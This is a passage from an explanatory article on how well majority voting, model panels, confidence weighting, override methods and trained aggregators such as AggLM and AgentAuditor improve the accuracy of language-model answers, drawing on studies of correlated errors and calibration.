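Here, agreement is a good guide to which answers are more likely to be right, but it is 15 points too high in every group. Expected calibration error summarises such gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{agreement}_b\right|$$

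where group b contains n with subscript b of the N questions. In this example it is 0.15. On GPQA, Ding measured 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.22 for mini with chain-of-thought prompts, while Mehta's agents had values from 0.09 to 0.17.

Given these results, a unanimous answer is about 85% likely to be right, though the figure could be as low as 76%. Accepting only unanimous answers would cover 40% of the questions. If the task requires 95% accuracy, no agreement threshold on these ten samples is good enough, and the accepted answers need some other check.

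The number of labelled questions in the top group matters most. Even if 60 unanimous answers are all correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%. A pilot with 25 questions might include only ten unanimous answers, far too few to set a threshold.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes that threshold look better than it is. To avoid this, the user can choose the threshold on 70% of the labelled questions and measure its accuracy on the other 30%. Mehta compared the unanimity rule with thresholds chosen this way over 500 random splits and got similar results from both.

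The calibration applies only to the settings that produced it. For example, if a one-token answer has only one alternative, 70% agreement at a temperature of 1 becomes about 84% at 0.5, although the answer is no more likely to be right. A new model version, prompt or type of question can also change how agreement relates to accuracy. Accuracy can differ between topics, and Mehta warns that a filter may skip rare types of question or minority languages more often than others. The user should therefore check the accuracy of the accepted answers and the share of questions answered for each important group.

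## Polling several models instead of one

Drawing more samples from one model can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Another model might not make the same mistake, because its developers used different data and training methods. If one model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, two others that name Canberra will outvote it.

A panel of several models that vote on the same question doesn't help if they all give the same wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. Shared errors are common. Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models can pick up the same misconceptions. When one model picks a wrong option on a multiple-choice test, the others often pick it too.

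### The effective number of votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven families overlap. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority label from 100 people. For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The average was 0.39.

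A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of votes, for n models with an average error correlation of ρ:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For the nine judges, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Each model scores 1 if it is wrong on an item and 0 if it is right. If every score has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of n scores has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. The share of the nine judges that are wrong therefore varies from item to item about as much as it would for 2.2 independent judges.

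As models join the panel, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, polled 32 models on the same kind of task and got only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Lowering the correlation helps more than adding models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 had 3.5 effective votes.

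Part of the correlation can come from mixing easy and hard questions. Suppose two models answer independently, and each is right 95% of the time on the easy half of a test and 45% on the hard half. Their errors over the whole test have a correlation of about 0.3 because both make most of their errors on the hard half. Kohli checked for this by shuffling each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent. The shuffled errors had an average correlation of 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of the 0.39.

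The effective number of votes does not predict which answer wins. The table shows two invented panels, each with three models (A, B and C), answering four yes/no questions.

| Question | Right in the first panel | Right in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both three-model panels, every model is right on two of the four questions and every pair of models has an error correlation of zero, so each panel has three effective votes. But the majority is right on one question in the first panel and three in the second. The panels differ in how the errors of all three models overlap, which an average of pairwise correlations doesn't measure.

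The formula also ignores whether the models that are wrong give the same wrong answer, which can decide the vote.

A panel can still be useful when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 judge configurations that check product labels for online shops. Their error correlation of 0.36 gives about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel was more accurate than any of its judges.

### How often models share a wrong answer

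Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured both whether models fail on the same questions and whether they make the same mistakes. Using answers from two public leaderboards, they calculated how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The chance rate of such agreement assumes that each model picks at random among the wrong options.

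| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Options | Same wrong option | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 4 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 42% | 13% |

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and found that the models' departures from human ratings were correlated too.

Two models shared more wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were both more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' regression on Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 14 percentage points more often than an average pair when both are wrong. On HuggingFace, the difference is about 5 points. Being from the same company adds 2 points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, other things being equal. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the effect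 of accuracy, since two models that both give the true answer to a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error.

Models from different developers can still make the same errors. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models tended to err on the same items.

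Kim and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion using a different measure of similarity. This measure adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities models give to all the options, not just their final choices. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

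Random choice among wrong options is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline for 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often the pair's wrong answers to each question would match anyway. Wrong answers still matched more often than this baseline, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

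They also looked for a way to spot similar models without an answer key. They ran the models' replies to open-ended prompts through a compression program, which saves more space on two texts together when they share patterns. The excess was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar. It hardly varied with how much the replies differed in meaning. The compression result went in the same direction on all ten benchmarks but was statistically clear on only four, so it is a weak guide to choosing a panel.

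Different models still give the same wrong answer less often than repeated samples from one model do. In Althoubi's tests on ten-option questions, two wrong answers from the same model matched 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 42% for pairs of different models on HuggingFace. The two comparisons used different models and questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### When the panel loses to its best member

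*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote over all 15 scored 84.3%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and three others also beat the vote. With the same individual accuracies but independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

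The 87% is harder to interpret than Kim and colleagues' figures. It may be the average, across questions, of the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers. However, that figure means little on a multiple-choice test, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, since they referred to a document missing from the prompt or to a ruling issued after the models were trained.

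Kohli's panel had the same problem on three of four tests. The table puts the results side by side, in per cent.

| Test | Models | Vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Choosing an explanation, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Choosing the better response, RewardBench | 9 | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |

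The comparison slightly overstates how good the best members are, because the researchers identified them from the same questions used to score them. The 15 models in the Colombian test averaged 74.6%, so the vote beat the average member by almost ten points. A panel is a reasonable choice for someone who has no idea which model is best, but someone who does know can lose accuracy by letting weaker models outvote it.

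### When a panel beats repeated sampling

*LLMs as a Jury* reports a clearer benefit. In its main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate answers to each problem, and either self-consistency or a panel chose among them. The panel was Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and the candidate that matched the most panel answers was selected. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the coverage of the 12 candidates in the last column.

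| Benchmark | Self-consistency | Panel | Any candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |

On AIME 2024, a vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B scored 43.3%, while a direct vote over one answer from each of the four models scored 70.0%.

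Some of this gain could come from adding stronger models rather than different ones. To separate the two effects, *LLMs as a Jury* compared panels of different models with repeated samples from each of the same models, so that average accuracy was equal. The mixed panels did better by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points, so there is little evidence outside one small benchmark that variety itself helps. According to the paper, the panel also does not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength.

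Its most useful contribution may be a simple model of how panels fail, which separates shared difficulty from shared wrong answers. Each problem's difficulty is expressed as the probability p that any given panel member gets it right. Members answer independently once p is fixed, but p varies between problems, so they tend to fail on the same ones. When a member is wrong, it gives one particular tempting answer with probability s, and otherwise a wrong answer that nobody else gives.

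If the members' average accuracy is a and their error correlation is ρ, the chance that all M members give the same wrong answer is

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

The product is the chance that every member is wrong, and s to the power M is the chance that they all give the tempting wrong answer.

For three models with 70% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.5, k = 1 and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.77, or about 15%. With independent errors, it would be only 2.7%. All three models give the same wrong answer on 7.7% of problems if s is 0.8, and on 1.0% if s is 0.4. The effective number of votes is 1.5 in both cases, because it depends on ρ and not on s.

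The model predicted the panel's accuracy on seven benchmarks with an average error of 2.8 points, using a, ρ and the pattern of wrong answers measured on labelled problems. It overestimated accuracy on the hardest benchmarks, predicting 53% on AIME 2025 when the panel scored 43%. The version with one tempting answer per problem was also too simple for MMLU-Pro, predicting unanimous errors on 41% of questions when the real figure was 14%. The main predictions therefore allow for several tempting answers.

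All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems and 3.0% of GPQA questions. Two of the six GPQA cases were correct answers that the grading software had rejected. In another, every model gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram. A unanimous vote was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro.

### Why 60% and 9.6% can both be right

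Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer in every sample, and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This seems to conflict with the 60% overlap between models that Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

The question format explains part of the gap. Helm's questions offer only three wrong options, while Tan and colleagues' take free-text answers, which give two mistaken models far more ways to differ.

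The two figures also cover different sets of questions. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues count every question on which Qwen repeated an error, including those that Llama got right, and they count a match only when Llama consistently repeats the same error.

The two methods can give very different figures for the same answers. In an invented example, Qwen repeats an error on 100 questions. Llama's usual answer is right on 50 of them, wrong in the same way as Qwen on 30, and wrong in a different way on 20. Kim and colleagues' method puts the overlap at 60%, because the models give the same wrong answer on 30 of the 50 questions both get wrong. If Llama gives the shared wrong answer in every sample on only 10 of those 30, Tan and colleagues' method puts the overlap at 10%, or 10 of Qwen's 100 repeated errors.

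The low figure suggests that a second model can help detect errors, because it will often disagree, in at least some samples, with a mistake that the first model always makes. It is weaker evidence that voting will fix the mistake, since the second model may be wrong too. The figure comes from a single pair of models, and the second was five times larger than the first.

### Averaging numerical estimates

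When the answer is a number, a panel can average its estimates instead of voting, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging can't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. If the true figure is 1,000 and three models estimate 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000, the geometric mean is about 21,500, which is further from the truth than the lowest estimate.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten. For N samples from one model, the expected squared error of the average is

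$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}$$

Here μ is the model's overall bias, A is the variance across questions of the error that all its samples share, and B is the random variation between samples on the same question. Only the last term shrinks as N grows. In the typical model, A made up about 91% of A + B, so averaging could remove very little. Averaging 30 samples reduced the typical model's average error by 1.7%. If the samples had shared no error on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

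Mixing models helped somewhat more. The correlation between the errors of two estimates was 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different ones. Teams of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than the best single-model team. One reason is that every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

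Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found a case where combining models did beat the best model. Fifteen models estimated the probabilities of events from a prediction market. Two methods learned from 160 earlier questions how to combine these estimates, and both were more accurate on 94 later questions than any single model or any simple average. This advantage depended on having questions with known outcomes to learn from.

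### Testing a panel before using it

A panel is worth its cost only if it does better than its best member would alone, and a few hundred labelled questions are enough for a rough answer:

1. Collect questions from the real task, preferably ones too recent for the models to have seen in training. In Douven's data, the apparent gap between large commercial models and small local ones shrank from 36% to 9% on questions that were settled after every model's training had ended.
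2. Record every model's answer to every question, and merge answers with the same meaning.
3. For each pair of models, count the questions on which both are right, only one is right, both give the same wrong answer, and both give different wrong answers.
4. Pick the best member using half of the questions, then compare it with the panel on the other half. Repeat this over many random splits.
5. Draw as many samples from the best member as there are models in the panel, and include a vote over those samples in the comparison.

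Almost any panel looks good when compared with its average member. Suppose that, on 300 test questions, the average member gets 216 right, the best member 240 and the panel 246. The panel is ten percentage points better than the average member but only two points better than the best. Suppose also that the panel is right and the best member wrong on 21 questions, and the reverse on 15. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 40% of the time, so these results would not justify paying for the other models.

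The counts in step 3 show which members are redundant. Two strong models that nearly always give the same wrong answers add little to each other, so it may help to replace one with a weaker model that makes different mistakes. When Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked among the top six, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower.

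If the best model alone is still more accurate than the panel, the other models can be used to check its answers. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 91% of those, compared with 63% of the rest. A user could accept the best model's answer when the others agree with it and send the remaining questions to a person.

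## Overruling the majority

When another model, a program or a further attempt contradicts the majority vote, the system must decide whether to replace the vote's answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang call such a replacement an override. An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged.

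With R rescues and D regressions over N questions, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta A = \frac{R-D}{N}$$

Suppose a method overrides the majority vote on 40 of 200 questions. It corrects 18 wrong answers (rescues), replaces 10 right answers with wrong ones (regressions), and swaps one wrong answer for another in the remaining 12. Accuracy rises by 8/200, or four percentage points, although 22 of the 40 overrides returned a wrong answer. A method with eight rescues and no regressions would gain the same four points, so it helps to know both counts.

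Regressions are easy to cause because the vote is usually right. If the vote is right on 80 of 100 questions, a checker that rejects 10% of those right answers causes eight regressions. The checker has to fix eight of the 20 wrong answers to break even.

### More reasoning, executed programs and a second model

Ma and Zhang tested overriding the majority answer on 150 questions from five recent maths contests, using three open reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. With 16 samples per vote, the majority answer was right 78.4% of the time on average.

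When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%). Even a perfect method of choosing among the samples would therefore have raised accuracy only to 87.7%, leaving more than half of the errors fixable only by generating new answers.

Each method they compared made eight new attempts at a question. It overrode the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on the same different answer. The attempts came from one of these sources:

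- the same model, reasoning again from scratch
- Python programs that the same model wrote to compute the answer, which the researchers then ran
- a second model, the "helper", reasoning about the question

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, at four agreement thresholds. It separates helpers that were more accurate than the original model from those that were less accurate.

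| Source of new attempts | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| More accurate helper | +8.59 | +5.03 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

More reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed the result, overriding only 1% of votes even at the lowest threshold. When the original vote was wrong, the new attempts usually split between several answers (60% of cases) or agreed on the same wrong answer again (31%).

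Programs did better. When five of the eight had to agree to overrule the majority, they produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six to agree eliminated the regressions and only reduced the rescues to 2.59. Many programs crashed, ran out of time or broke the rules, which limited the gain. When all eight had to agree, two thirds of the wrong votes stood because at least one program gave no usable answer.

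An earlier experiment in the same paper helps explain why programs worked. It used programs written by gpt-oss-20b and either ran them or asked the model to predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions led to no overrides at the same threshold. The gain came from only five distinct questions, so its size is uncertain, but running the programs evidently provided information that the model's own reasoning did not. A program that runs correctly can still solve the wrong problem.

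The largest gains in the table came from more accurate helpers, which makes them less useful than they look. With Qwen3-30B as its helper, R1-8B improved from 69.6% to 83.6%. But a simple vote over the helper's eight answers scored 84.0%, so the 16 samples from R1-8B used extra compute without improving accuracy. The combination did not clearly beat the more accurate model on its own in any of the six pairings.

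Raising the threshold didn't always make overrides more reliable. With more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven of eight attempts agreed, but only 54% were when all eight did. The second figure comes from five questions, so the drop may be due to chance. A stricter threshold can only remove overrides, so a lower count of regressions may reflect fewer overrides.

### Weighting votes by confidence

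Reweighting takes less compute because it changes how existing votes count instead of making new attempts. One version has the model state its confidence with each answer, then adds up the confidence for each option.

Suppose five samples give an answer for the capital of Australia. Three give Sydney, with confidence scores of 60, 55 and 60 out of 100, and two give Canberra, with scores of 95 and 90. An ordinary vote returns Sydney by three to two, but a vote that adds up the confidence scores returns Canberra by 185 to 175. If the three Sydney samples had each had a confidence score of 80, Sydney would have won both votes.

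This works only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. Bahuguna measured answer-token margins and found no such difference.

### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a different correction for human crowds in 2017. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule then picks the answer that is more popular than the respondents predicted, even if most of them rejected it.

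Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, explain the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The right answer is no, because the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 80% of respondents say yes and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know about Harrisburg, but they also know that Philadelphia is more famous, so they expect 80% of people to say yes. The average prediction for yes is

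$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.92$$

Only 80% say yes, less than the predicted 92%. The other 20% say no, more than the predicted 8%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer and the rule returns it.

More generally, let w be the share of respondents who know the answer. Let u be the average prediction for the popular wrong answer among those who don't know, and v the average among those who do. The rule overturns the wrong answer if

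$$(1-w)\,u + w\,v > 1-w$$

The informed minority therefore also has to expect many others to answer wrongly. If the people who knew about Harrisburg assumed that nearly everyone else did too, and predicted only 10% for yes, the average prediction would be 78%. Yes would then be more popular than predicted, so the rule would wrongly return it.

The result also depends on what the uninformed predict. If they expected only 75% to say yes, while the informed still expected 80%, the average prediction would be 76% and yes would win again. If nobody knows the answer, a surprising number of votes for one option is unrelated to whether that option is correct.

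Repeated samples from one model don't naturally form such a crowd. They come from the same weights and the same prompt, so a sample with the answer no isn't based on information that the others lack. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also collected answers and predictions with separate prompts, so no prediction was paired with a particular respondent's answer. If the model's average prediction is 70% for yes, the rule returns yes whenever more than 70% of the samples are yes, so the prediction acts as a threshold and doesn't reflect the knowledge of an informed minority.

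### Five rules on four sets of questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared the surprisingly popular rule with majority voting and three other rules. One returned the single most confident answer, one weighted votes by confidence, and one weighted each vote by the model's prediction of how popular that answer would be. They tested five open models from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families, with between 4 and 235 billion parameters, and drew 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures.

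All the questions had two possible answers. They included 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 100 from each of three other sets: BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a temperature of 1, averaged over the models. The Com2Sense column leaves out Gemma.

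| Rule | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 19.7 | 72.0 | 63.7 | 50.7 |
| Majority vote | 18.9 | 73.6 | 46.4 | 50.1 |
| Most confident answer | 15.6 | 71.8 | 48.1 | 52.5 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 15.6 | 73.8 | 46.1 | 50.5 |
| Popularity-weighted vote | 18.8 | 71.9 | 44.2 | 49.1 |
| Surprisingly popular | 19.3 | 74.0 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

No rule consistently beat a single sample. Confidence weighting gained almost two points on BoolQ but lost four on Humanity's Last Exam, and on the forecasting questions every rule was about as accurate as a coin toss. Even when votes from all five models were pooled, for 125 votes per question, no rule was reliably better.

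GPT-oss-120b scored 65.0% on Com2Sense with one sample and 41.2% with a vote, but part of this steep fall may come from a difference in how the two figures were calculated. For both figures to be correct, the model would have to answer correctly in about 40% of its samples, on average, on the questions that the vote got wrong, even if it was always right on the others. With so many close votes, the winning answer should often change from one batch of samples to the next. Yet it changed in only 1.5% of the Com2Sense cases when the temperature went from 0.7 to 1.0.

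On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, reversing the surprise rule to choose the answer that was *less* popular than predicted gave the right answer 80% of the time. An appendix to the paper describes large gains from the normal rule on these questions, but the results show none. The reversed rule still isn't a useful method. The models did much worse than a coin toss on these questions, and reversing any yes/no rule that is right 20% of the time gives one that is right 80% of the time. On the other question sets, the reversed rule was no better than chance, so nobody could know when to use it without an answer key.

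The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at judging whether an answer was right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using these predictions to flag risky questions for a search, a tool or a person, rather than to pick the answer.

They also tested whether models agree on prompts that have no correct answer. They generated 10,000 prompts, each with 32 random characters followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models match only as often as expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter, and 1 if they always match. Some pairs reached about 0.35. If both models picked the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean they matched on about 51% of the prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

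Shared facts can't explain this, because the prompts have no right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute it to tendencies that the models share, which fits the other evidence that different models make the same errors. But the test doesn't show what those tendencies are. For example, two models might both favour a letter that appears in the string, and that habit might not affect their answers to real questions.

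The main results are limited because all the models were open and the exam subset was very small. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval for one model's accuracy was often almost 20 points wide, so a real gain of three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

The yes/no format is arguably the least favourable one for majority voting, because all wrong votes go to the same answer, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call it the most favourable setting for these rules because vote shares are easy to define. The results are good evidence against relying on these rules for yes/no questions, but weaker evidence about questions with many possible answers.

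### When different weights can help

There is a better case for weighting when the voters are different models and some are more reliable than others. On two-option questions with independent errors, the best weight for a model with accuracy p is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If three models have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, their weights are about 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, so the best model outvotes the other two even when they agree with each other. The weighted vote would be right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for an ordinary majority vote. But since it always returns the best model's answer here, using that model alone would give the same result with one model call instead of three.

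If nobody knows the models' accuracies, it is sometimes possible to estimate them from how often the models agree over many questions. Let $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. If errors are independent and each model is equally accurate whichever option is correct, models i and j agree with probability

$$p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) = \frac{1 + a_i a_j}{2}$$

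In the example, the first model agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 58% of the time. Doubling these rates and subtracting 1 gives 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. The first model's value is then

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.32}{0.16}} = 0.8$$

which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, with no answer key required. (The calculation assumes that the models are better than chance, since three models that were wrong equally often would agree just as much.)

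This method can identify the reliable models only if the models don't share their mistakes, and the evidence from model panels shows that they often do. Suppose the two weaker models always give the same answer but are still right only 70% of the time. They now agree with the best model 66% of the time. The same calculation puts their accuracy at 100% and the best model's at 66%, so the weighted vote follows the two weaker models.

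### Training a model to combine solutions

Reweighting uses only the final answers and a few numbers attached to them, but a model that reads the solutions can look for mistakes in each one. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) trains a model called AggLM to do this.

AggLM receives a problem and eight attempted solutions. Its prompt states that any, all or none of them may be correct, and instructs it to fix mistakes, combine useful ideas and write a final solution. AggLM was trained with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 maths problems with known answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Both AggLM and the model that wrote the training solutions started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model.

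The table shows accuracy in per cent on four maths contests with 30 problems each, using solutions from Qwen3-1.7B.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote over eight | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Same prompt, no training | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| AggLM | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| At least one of eight correct | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

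AggLM beat majority voting by 2.8 to 5.4 points. The original model, given the same prompt but no further training, did worse than voting on two contests and about one point better on the other two, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the gain. Extra maths training doesn't explain it either. When Zhao and colleagues trained the original model to solve the same 40,000 problems, its accuracy per solution changed by between −1.1 and +4.7 points and stayed well below AggLM's.

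The mixture of training examples turned out to matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues called an example hard if the majority of its eight solutions gave the wrong answer and easy if the majority was right. They kept every hard example and varied the number of easy ones. Averaged over the four contests, the results were:

| Easy examples per 100 hard ones | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
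| 5 | 45.7% |
| 50 | 46.5% |
| 270 (all of them) | 43.0% |
| No training | 41.5% |

A model trained only on cases where the majority was wrong did worse than an ordinary majority vote, which averages 42.4%. Zhao and colleagues explain that a model trained on hard examples alone seldom earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. Another plausible reason is that it never sees a case where keeping the majority answer is correct. A model trained with all the easy examples included sees too few cases where the majority is wrong. Adding five easy examples per 100 hard ones produced most of the gain.

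AggLM improved on majority voting most when the leading answer had few votes. When most of the eight solutions agreed, it did about as well as the vote. It also beat voting on solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, which were not in its training data, by about one point on each AIME contest and by 4 to 8 points on the HMMT contests.

AggLM can also solve a problem that all eight attempts got wrong. In one example, the task was to find the area of a region in a plane and add two numbers from the result, and AggLM worked out the correct answer, 510. Part of its gain may therefore come from solving the problem again with the earlier attempts as hints, instead of from recognising a correct minority answer. A correct answer is equally useful either way, but one reached by solving the problem again is not a consensus of the samples.

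Scoring each solution separately was less effective. Zhao and colleagues chose the solution with the highest score from AceMath-72B, a much larger reward model for maths. This gave 56.6% on AIME 2024, more than 11 points below majority voting. The reward model did beat voting on the much weaker solutions that Qwen3-1.7B generated with its reasoning turned off, so its usefulness depends on which errors the solutions contain.

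### Checking where solutions diverge

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, present a method that makes a model compare solutions at the point where they start to differ. They call it AgentAuditor, and it works like this:

1. Split each solution into short steps.
2. Merge steps with similar embeddings, so that solutions with the same beginning share a path and form branches where they diverge.
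3. At each fork, show a model the shared steps and the next few steps of every branch.
4. Ask it to choose the branch with the best reasoning, and continue until one answer remains.

In one example, agents have to work out how many pizzas a group needs. Cheese pizzas have 12 slices and pepperoni pizzas have 8. One agent adds the two kinds of slice together too early, and another counts an extra person. Both get the wrong total, but comparing the branches of their reasoning shows where each went wrong.

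Yang and colleagues also trained the model that chooses between branches, using pairs in which one branch leads to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. They balanced the examples so that the model couldn't learn simply to follow or oppose the branch with more support.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each of three methods answered correctly, separately for questions where the majority was right and questions where it was wrong but a minority was right. The judge reads the complete solutions and picks one, while the solver works the problem out again.

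| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Solver | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

By definition, majority voting scores 100% on questions where the majority is right and 0% where it is wrong. Whether another method beats it depends on how common each type of question is. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor changed 2.7% of the right votes to wrong answers and corrected 65.4% of the wrong ones in the table. It therefore beats majority voting if there are more than about four such wrong votes for every 100 right ones. The judge changed 10.4% of the right votes to wrong answers and corrected 6.7% of the wrong ones, so it would need more than about 155 for every 100. Yang and colleagues give the percentages without the number of questions, so the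 precision of these figures is unclear.

AgentAuditor beat voting by an average of 3.2 points across four benchmarks and four systems in which several agents discuss a problem. The gain shrank as the agents improved. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where voting already scored over 92%, the gain was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

Two sets of factual questions show rescues and regressions most clearly. Three agents answered each question, and every method had to choose from their answers. The next table converts the published percentages into approximate counts per 1,000 questions.

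| Questions | Method | Rescues | Regressions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Judge | 61 | 54 | +7 |
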